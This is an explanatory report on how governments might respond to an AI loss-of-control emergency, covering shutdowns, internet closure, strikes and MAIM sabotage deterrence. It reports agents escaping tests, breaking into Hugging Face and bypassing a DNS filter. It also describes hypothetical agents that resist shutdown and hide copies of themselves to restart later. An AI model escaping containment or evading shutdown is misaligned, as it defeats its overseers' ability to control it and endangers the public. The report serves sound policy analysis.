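# Why governments would disagree over shutdown, destruction or war in an AI emergency

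## What an AI emergency would ask governments to decide

An AI emergency is a sudden incident in which AI systems cause serious harm, usually in more than one country, and nobody can easily stop them. Most planning for such incidents concerns AI agents, which use software tools and networks to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Governments have emergency procedures for reactor accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks, but no shared procedure for agents that copy themselves from one country's computers to another's. If agents did spread this way, a response that makes sense against one cause might be useless or dangerous against another.

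Suppose one morning the power grid fails in parts of two countries, a third loses control of its water pumps, and the largest port of a fourth shuts down. By the afternoon engineers have found the same AI agents, still copying themselves, on all the affected systems. The agents draw much of their computing power from data centres in two other countries, one of which is a military rival of the countries that lost power. No company recognises the agents as its own, and nobody claims to have released them. That evening six governments have to decide what to do.

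The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, has run an exercise on a similar emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which the players advised the US president as members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water systems and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had hit other countries, and the culprit was unknown. The players learned only in the second turn, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide. They therefore had to recommend a response before they knew who or what was responsible, and the responses they favoured for different culprits were incompatible. For example, mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait conflicts with asking China to help lock down networks. Of the 50 players,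 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former US officials. All of them played American roles, so the exercise provides some evidence of how US advisers would reason but none of how another government would respond.

No incident on this scale has occurred. In November 2026 Vishal Mathur of the Hindustan Times rounded up the year's cases, none of which brought down a power grid or a port. They include the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four disclosures by Anthropic of models that reached real systems during tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, a rate that implies a low bar for what counts as an incident.

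### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording is more useful for planning because it separates cases in which governments can still regain control from those in which they can't.

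Other definitions of loss of control are less demanding. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares with the earlier edition's wording, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses nearly the same definition. Several of the 2026 incidents would plausibly meet it, but few if any would meet the Report's. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal such incidents, distinguishes three degrees of severity: a "deviation" does harm but is easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does severe damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent.

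On the first evening of the scenario, none of the six governments could say which of these it faced. People learn whether recovery is extremely costly by attempting it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, so one government could declare an emergency over what another regards as a very large computer failure.

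People disagree about how likely this scenario is. The Report judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks, often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. The summer's incidents came after that judgement. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and got into another company's systems, weakens the claim that agents often cannot adapt to obstacles. It does not show that agents could survive a determined effort to remove them.

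### Four possible causes

The agents in the scenario could have got onto those systems in at least four ways.

- **Accident.** Nobody meant any harm. Many agents, each doing its assigned job, interact faster than people can follow and start to compete for electricity, money or computing power until something breaks.
- **Criminal misuse.** A person or group released the agents for gain or out of conviction. The Report's list of possible motives includes malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems.
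- **State attack.** A government sent the agents against its rivals.
- **A system working against its operators.** The agents pursue goals that conflict with what their developers or users intended, and they hide their actions or resist shutdown in order to keep pursuing them. Researchers call such a system misaligned.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a range from accidental to intentional loss of control, and adds that people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

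A state attack fits awkwardly in the list. While an intelligence service still steers its agents, they are under its control, and by the Report's definition the incident is a cyberattack with new tools. But other governments cannot see whether the service is steering the agents. The service can also lose control of agents it released on purpose, and the incident is then both an attack and a loss of control. A term that leaves the cause open is therefore useful. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses "rogue AI" for any system responsible for a loss of control, whatever made it behave as it did.

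### Matching the response to the incident

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) contains the most developed scheme for choosing a response. It starts from the Report's definition and sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible, since only preparation could help with those. It divides the remaining cases into accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, the harm comes from the way systems interact and stops when someone breaks the connection between them. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever people try against it.

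For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Against an adversary, he recommends escalating steps, each of which officials would authorise deliberately and keep in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Gruetzemacher also separates containment from neutralisation. Containment stops the system from spreading or acting further by cutting off what it depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Neutralisation removes the threat so that governments can safely lift the containment. If they lift it too early, the threat could return. He imagines an agent that has hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent once restrictions ease. This scenario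 is speculative, and he says it would take long planning and large-scale theft of credentials. But it explains why a government that had successfully cut its networks might not dare to reconnect them, even as the losses from containment grew each day.

Incidents of either kind fall into three classes of severity, according to how much disruption of critical infrastructure they justify.

| Class | What the incident justifies | Example for an accident | Example against an adversary |
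|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant restriction of critical infrastructure | An automatic kill switch at one facility | Isolating the affected systems, up to a whole data centre |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions | A regulator's emergency shutdown of AI systems across several sectors | Cutting or dividing networks, closing cloud regions |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Switching off power and industrial production |

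Governments should move up a class only if the incident's damage is at least roughly as great as the damage the response would do. An incident would have to do terrible damage to justify a Class 2 response, because loss of power would interrupt medicine, food and water for perhaps billions of people. Gruetzemacher concedes that the lines between classes are grey. He also expects a jump in scale after Class 0, since an incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached a great many. The agents in the scenario have already spread that far, so the governments would be considering Class 1 measures from the start.

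Those governments would also struggle to tell which column of the table applied. On the first day, a runaway interaction between harmless agents could look much like a swarm of agents trying to survive. If officials mistake such a swarm for an accident, they reset the breakers after a few hours and the agents return. They may also keep networks down for weeks over a fault that had already ended, because they mistook it for an adversary. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't help with this because it leaves out detection and verification. It also leaves out geopolitics and has no category for people who might be behind the agents. He wrote it as a preliminary scheme, and nobody has tried it in a real emergency.

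### Four responses

A leader could defend any of four responses on the first evening of an AI emergency. Limited containment means isolating the systems known to be affected and taking no larger action while investigators establish the facts. A coordinated shutdown means that many governments close data centres, cloud regions or networks together. Destruction means disabling the AI's hardware by sabotage or military strikes. The most extreme method is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics over a wide area. Retaliation means punishing a state the government holds responsible.

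| Response | Nearest class | Cost | Speed | Governments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited containment | 0 or low 1 | Local outages, mostly reversible | Fast where operators cooperate | One per site, or none if a company acts by itself |
| Coordinated shutdown | 1 or 2 | Severe disruption of trade and services | As slow as the last government to agree | Every state where the agents are running |
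| Destruction | 2 | Permanent damage and a risk of war | Fast once a leader gives the order | One |
| Retaliation | None | Lasting hostility or war | Fast once a leader gives the order | One |

The global measures that one government could take alone are very destructive or of doubtful value. Vermeer chose three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and without partners: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that hunt the rogue system. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable. The internet's redundancy would make it hard to shut down, and a HEMP attack would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war. Limited containment causes little disruption and needs few governments, but it does not stop copies of the system that investigators have not found or cannot reach.

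The table has no class for retaliation because retaliation does nothing to the agents. Its purpose is to change a state's behaviour. Its value, unlike that of a shutdown, depends on attribution, which means deciding who or what caused the incident.

### Who could carry them out

Heads of government control rather little of what these responses require. Developers can cut off access to a model and are the most likely to notice that something is wrong with it. Gruetzemacher thinks that without significant regulation, they are the only parties likely to stop an adversarial incident before it escalates beyond Class 0. They have these advantages only while the model runs on machines they control. Once somebody has copied or published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, its developer cannot shut down the copies.

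Companies that run clouds and networks can suspend accounts and disconnect servers, and they see traffic that governments do not. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercise noted that the US government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the agents were doing. They rated its ability to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial control systems as poor, and pointed out that it would also need help from the foreign manufacturers of many robots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms share little information with one another even in normal times.

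Ordinarily, only the state where a data centre stands can order it to close. In the scenario, much therefore depends on two governments whose countries have had no blackout. One of them is a rival of the victims and might be asked to shut down its own computing industry for their sake. If it refuses, the remaining option is military force, using cyber units, missiles or, in a few countries, nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher writes that no single nation could manage a major, widely distributed incident without either securing other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

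### When failing to act together is a coordination failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for every government than one they could have reached by acting together. Not every failure to cooperate is of this kind. In an invented example, two governments would each lose 40 from a shutdown and 100 from the continued spread of the agents, and the shutdown works only if both join. Each loses 40 if both join and 100 if neither does. A government that shuts down alone loses 140, because it bears the losses from both the shutdown and the spread.

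If one government puts the probability that the other will join at *p*, its expected loss from joining is 40*p* + 140(1 − *p*), or 140 − 100*p*. Its loss from staying out is 100, so joining is better only if *p* is above 0.4. A coordination failure can therefore occur even between two governments that understand the danger perfectly and want the same thing. If each puts the other's chance of joining at 30 per cent, both stay out and lose 100 each, when they could have lost 40 each by joining.

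The two governments might disagree about the facts. Suppose the second honestly believes the agents have already stopped spreading and will do only 5 more in damage. Given that belief, it is sensible to refuse a shutdown that would cost it 40, and the belief may turn out to be right. The governments might also agree on the facts but have conflicting interests. Suppose the second government's economy is built on data centres, so a shutdown would cost it 200. It would refuse even if it were certain that its partner would join, and the partner's saving of 60 is too small to compensate it for an extra loss of 100.

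In all three cases the shutdown does not happen, so they look the same to an observer, but each needs a different remedy. Better evidence can settle a disagreement about facts but not a conflict of interest, which only payment or pressure might resolve. In a coordination failure, the governments need good reason to believe that the others will act. The rival state in the scenario could also disguise a conflict of interest as doubt about the evidence, and the other five governments would find this hard to prove on the first evening, when they had so little evidence.

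## The case for a coordinated shutdown

Supporters of a coordinated shutdown want governments to act on the first evening, before anyone knows who released the agents. Shutting down the computers running the agents has much the same effect whether the culprit is a careless company, a criminal or an intelligence service. Investigators can keep working during the shutdown, and if they find the danger was small, governments can switch the computers back on.

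The shutdown has to be joint because the agents copy themselves across borders. Suppose one government closes every infected data centre on its territory and cleans the machines. When it reconnects them, copies still running abroad can return through the same weakness, unless engineers have repaired it by then. The country would then have gone through a shutdown for only a few days' protection. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British policy institute Chatham House, compares threats of this kind to infectious diseases, which political boundaries do little to stop.

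Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, make a parallel argument about AI development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until it is safe to do so. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. In an emergency the delay would be far shorter, because an agent already running abroad would not have to be trained and would need only a connection.

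A shutdown can be worthwhile even if the danger is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint shutdown does 1 unit of harm for each week it lasts, and a catastrophe would do 100. Let *p* be the probability that the agents will cause the catastrophe if nobody stops them, and *s* the probability that a shutdown lasting *n* weeks would prevent it. The shutdown is worthwhile if 100*ps* is greater than *n*. If it lasts one week and has a 50 per cent chance of working, *p* need only be above 2 per cent. Scher and colleagues argue similarly about superintelligence. They consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

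Whether a shutdown is justified depends heavily on how long it must last and how likely it is to work. If it must last ten weeks, the probability of a catastrophe must be above 20 per cent to justify it. If it also has only a one in ten chance of working, even a certain catastrophe would not justify it. Supporters therefore have to show that the shutdown would probably work and could end soon.

### Preparing to act together

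Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance because they think governments would take too long if they improvised a response to an AI crisis. Their precedent is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials led the drafting of a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, and the text was ready years before governments agreed at Kigali in 2016.

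For AI, the equivalent would be a set of "red lines", risks that governments agree beforehand not to accept. When an incident crossed one, companies would shut down models according to a joint plan. Each government would also have emergency powers, subject to the courts, to temporarily restrict operators when conditions fixed in advance were met. Wilkinson and colleagues believe that binding global rules for controlling autonomous systems in a crisis are decades away at best. They therefore urge developers not to wait for a treaty before building in "kill switches", which stop or pause an AI system immediately.

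A developer's kill switch would not reach copies that somebody else runs. Even with red lines, governments could disagree about whether an incident had crossed one, but they would save time by arguing only about the facts.

The MIRI proposal would create much of what a joint shutdown needs, although Scher and colleagues designed it for another purpose. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To enforce these limits, a coalition led by the United States and China would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The governing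 council would begin with only the United States and China, because a small group can change the rules faster.

With such a system in place, governments would know where the large computing clusters were, and have inspectors inside them, before an emergency began. Otherwise, they would have to find many of the clusters while the agents were spreading.

The agreement would not, however, switch off an AI system that had already escaped, and it deliberately keeps existing AI in use. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, since controlling models that are already running would require more invasive measures. An inventory of chips would also become less useful over time, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of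 10<sup>22</sup> operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them. Their agreement would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such terms. Wilkinson and colleagues give reasons to expect continued reluctance. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

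### What governments could switch off

A shutdown could be as small as withdrawing one product or as large as an attempt to close the internet.

| What goes off | Who can do it | What stops working | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's service | The developer, by choice or under a government's order | Customers' access to the model, and any agents that depend on that service | Copies on other machines, and every other model |
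| A developer's computing clusters | The developer, or the companies that house its machines | All the models on those clusters, with training and testing | Copies elsewhere, and other developers' models |
| Data centres in a region | Their owners, the power companies or the local government | Everything those buildings host, most of it unrelated to the incident | Data centres in other regions, phones and personal computers |
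| A national network | A government that can compel the country's network companies | Traffic across the border and, at the extreme, inside it | Agents on machines that still have power, and some satellite and private links |
| The global internet | No single government with any confidence | Most long-distance communication, payments and remote control of infrastructure | Agents on machines that still have power, anywhere |

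Withdrawing one model does the least damage to bystanders. It might work even though no company in the scenario recognises the agents as its own, because agents do not always run their own copy of a model. If they were sending requests to a commercial model through stolen accounts, its developer could stop them in every country at once by withdrawing it.

A developer that shuts down its clusters stops its internal work as well as its public products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from one of OpenAI's internal tests, so withdrawing a public product would not have stopped them.

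The harm to bystanders grows sharply when governments close whole data centres. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of a single American county. The figure is old and the range is wide, but shutting down those data centres would affect people far outside the United States. Vermeer still thinks that where authorities can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack.

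A government could go further and cut its whole country off from the global internet. Vermeer suggests that the United States might be able to do this if it could compel all the large American backbone companies to act together. Isolation would keep foreign copies of the agents out but leave the domestic copies in contact with one another. It would also prevent American companies from reaching the machines they operate abroad, including any they wanted to shut down.

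The larger closures reach more copies of the agents, but most also require more governments to take part, and each additional government lowers the chance that all will comply.

### Shutting down the internet

In a paper for RAND, Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the global internet quickly, through its routing, its domain names or its physical connections. He thinks the routing and domain-name measures might work for a time, but only under assumptions he doubts.

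Routing determines the path data takes between the roughly 200,000 separately managed networks that make up the internet. If all the largest backbone companies stopped providing routes, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and probably trigger automatic repairs. Even if all the companies cooperated, a very capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

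The domain name system finds the numerical address that matches a name such as example.com. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations operate them. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The US government would therefore have more influence over domain names than over routing, and Vermeer thinks they might be the easier target. But many other servers keep their own copies of the root records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses would not need to look them up. Vermeer argues that people need domain names much more than a capable AI does.

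Physical disconnection would be more thorough, but it is much harder. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points worldwide. More than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned, and such cables reportedly carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Closing the small number of exchange points that handle a large share of international traffic would cause serious disruption. Closing every exchange point would require near-unanimous agreement among governments and thousands of people working at hundreds of sites. Traffic could still travel by satellite and over the private cables of large technology companies. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in the time available.

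All of these measures would at best contain the agents. Copies would continue to run on any machine that still had power, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would have to last until the removal was complete, so *n* in the invented calculation above would be large.

Many of Vermeer's doubts depend on his assumption that the AI is extremely capable. A weaker system might rely on ordinary routes and domain names and lose contact with its copies when these failed, but governments could seldom justify closing the internet to stop it. Vermeer also thinks that governments that had planned together could respond quickly with local, regional and national measures. His analysis is therefore a strong argument against improvising a global internet shutdown, but a much weaker one against preparing many smaller, coordinated closures.

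### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States accidentally tested the smallest kind of closure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Fable 5 was the version for general use, with safeguards that restricted the cybersecurity abilities of the underlying Mythos model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

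The government's order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so that night it cut off every user, including Americans. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before, although the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates their renewed access to 30 June.

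No agent had escaped. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that they feared people would misuse it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, which the order did not affect, could also find the vulnerabilities. The directive restricted who could use the two models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, described it as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

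The suspension supports the claim that a small shutdown can be fast and reversible. Within hours, one government stopped a service used around the world, and the service was back less than three weeks later. This was possible because the developer was American, controlled the service and obeyed. The legal power to compel it probably mattered, since Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as those of encryption programs in the 1990s, had generally failed. Anthropic's customers, however, had access to the models but no copies of them. If they had held copies, the order would have worked no better than the controls on encryption.

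Governments abroad were alarmed at how easily Washington had cut off access. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the order confirmed a European fear that the United States could use access to its AI as a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council (2026), in *Fable 5, Mythos 5*, pointed to the lack of notice and called for greater European digital autonomy. Tom's Hardware, in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries had asked Washington to lift the controls.

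The order was unilateral, so these reactions are poor evidence of how allies would respond to a shutdown they had helped plan. But they do suggest that allies will be less willing to leave control of a shutdown to the United States. If other countries respond by building their own models, a US order will cover less of the world's AI, and a future halt will need the consent of more governments.

The June settlement included some preparation for next time. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its new models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (methods of bypassing a model's safeguards) and a shared procedure for responding to them. The company hoped this would be the start of a template for global coordination. So far it involves one government and a few companies from the same country.

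### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was the company's own decision. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on domain-name lookups and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with software tools. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

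The pause shows that a developer can halt work inside its own clusters without a government order. Other countries have less reason to object to a pause in training than to an order like the one in June, because a pause in training delays future models but leaves existing services running. But foreign governments can do little to check that such a pause is complete, and OpenAI's decision did not bind any other developer.

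### Countries that cannot afford a shutdown

Some countries depend heavily on the systems a joint shutdown would close. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developing countries mostly lack their own frontier AI and rely on American or Chinese technology. Countries depend even more broadly on the internet. Vermeer lists industrial control, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the activities a shutdown would disrupt. If a country's hospitals or water systems run on services hosted abroad, closing those services could do more harm there than the agents have done.

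Supporters could offer to exempt essential services, but every exemption leaves the agents computers to run on, and a government that wanted to protect its industry could classify much of it as essential. A stricter rule would allow essential systems to continue only if their operators disconnected them from outside networks. A hospital could then keep using records stored in its own building, but it would lose any software that runs in a foreign data centre.

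Governments would also want to know who decides on the exemptions. In June, American companies and agencies were the first customers to regain access to Mythos 5. That gives other countries good reason to demand a written list of exemptions before they let anyone shut down services they rely on.

The more durable remedy is to make the shutdown less harmful. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that international institutions include crisis preparation in their technical assistance to countries with limited digital infrastructure, and that governments set up regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities. Such help would give the poorest countries a practical reason to join. It would need to include manual controls and local backups, because a government that cannot keep its water running without the network would be right to refuse a shutdown, even if it agreed that the agents were dangerous.

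## The case for destroying the system by strikes or sabotage

While governments negotiate a shutdown, the agents keep spreading. Suppose, for illustration, that they begin in one data centre and double the number they occupy every twelve hours. They would be running in 64 after three days and, if they could reach that many, in more than 16,000 after a week. A government could have ended the emergency by destroying the first building on the first day, but after a week of talks it would need help from dozens of other governments.

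Supporters of destruction argue that the system may become impossible to stop before any negotiation could finish. They add that one capable state can act alone, without relying on partners to keep their promises, and even if the government hosting the agents refuses to act. But the ability to act alone also creates what researchers call the unilateralist's curse. When several governments could each order a strike, the most mistaken one may decide for all of them.

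An attack could come at three stages. The system might still be under development in a rival country, before anyone has lost control of it. It might have escaped but be running in a data centre that the attacker has located. Or it might already have spread around the world. An early attacker would have few targets but little proof that the danger is real. By the time the proof is overwhelming, there may be too many targets to destroy.

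### Striking a known data centre

Large data centres are hard to hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

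A strike ends the emergency only if the system is in the targeted building and nowhere else. Suppose investigators have checked ten other sites and are 90 per cent sure that each is clean. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are clean is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. The strike would probably leave at least one copy running, which could spread again. Vermeer left missile strikes on computing and power infrastructure out of his analysis because he thought they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale.

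Cutting a building's electricity also stops its computers, and engineers can restore the power if the shutdown was a mistake. A missile might destroy the records that investigators need to find other copies of the agents or learn who released them. The case for a strike is therefore strongest when there are very few copies and the host government cannot or will not cut the power. In the scenario, the rival state would probably treat a missile on its territory as an act of war, whatever the building contained.

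### Sabotaging a project before anything escapes

The best-known argument for acting earlier comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

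They reason that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Either possibility would give rivals a motive to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

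The trigger is an AI project that a rival believes poses an unacceptable risk. Hendrycks's most frequent example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and build more capable successors. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists other critical capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology.

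A state that suspected such a project would begin with espionage. If it confirmed its suspicion, it could sabotage the work covertly, perhaps by corrupting a model during training. If the rival carried on, the state could turn to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The final step would be to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a similar regime, includes the supply chains for AI chips among the possible targets.

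Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this arrangement to be stable because they think espionage and sabotage are relatively easy. A single worried rival can disable a project by recruiting an insider, hacking the developer or interfering during the long period of construction. A government that expects to lose its project this way has little reason to start. The arrangement needs no treaty, as long as the major powers recognise their situation. They think the likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and prevents many losses of control.

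MAIM works by making the dangerous project fail, rather than through retaliation as mutual assured destruction does. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it does not depend on attribution, because a government may abandon a project it expects someone to sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible. This is reasonable for the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder. But sabotage can serve as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and understands what it is supposed to stop doing. A developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may restart it.

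Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as the default, but they do not expect it to remain stable without deliberate effort. They want the major powers to tell one another which activities would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. Developers would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals might find threatening. Inspections and technology for verifying the location of chips would gradually reduce the need for spies.

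### Whether rivals could see the trigger

The arrangement depends on governments knowing what their rivals are building. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they could. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these may be poor measures of progress if the important advances are in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency has understood them. The work is spread across many companies, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and several have more than one site. Finally, the spying is provocative, because an agent who can check on a rival's progress can probably steal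 the research too.

These difficulties could produce two kinds of error. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage then provokes retaliation. In the opposite error, American agencies miss a new kind of model and China gains a decisive lead. Each government knows that the other might misread it, so each has a reason to attack first for fear that the other is about to attack.

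The red line is also hard to draw. MIRI points out that AI already helps researchers to build better AI, and that its contribution grows gradually. A government could approach full automation of AI research in steps so small that none of them justified an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. Developers also often improve a model considerably after training.

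*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states enough leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because the threat is supposed to secure the inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry it out. The threat would first have to be aimed at something easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside the AI industry, and states tend to resist that kind of blackmail.

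In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. Frightened governments with poor intelligence might attack early even without MAIM, and agreed steps and inspections would make this less likely. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They say the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down its power grid.

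The first of these replies is fair to MAIM, but it does not show that it would make rivals more visible. The comparison with the grid is weaker. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With AI research, rivals may not know whether anybody has crossed the line. Ambiguity about the penalty can deter people, but it is much harder to deter an activity that nobody can reliably detect.

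### Whether sabotage would be enough

Even if a government correctly identified a dangerous project, it might not be able to stop it. MIRI argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier saved version if someone corrupts a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware often includes several types of machine run by several operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's critique draws on, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and the outcome of an exercise depends partly on its designers' assumptions.

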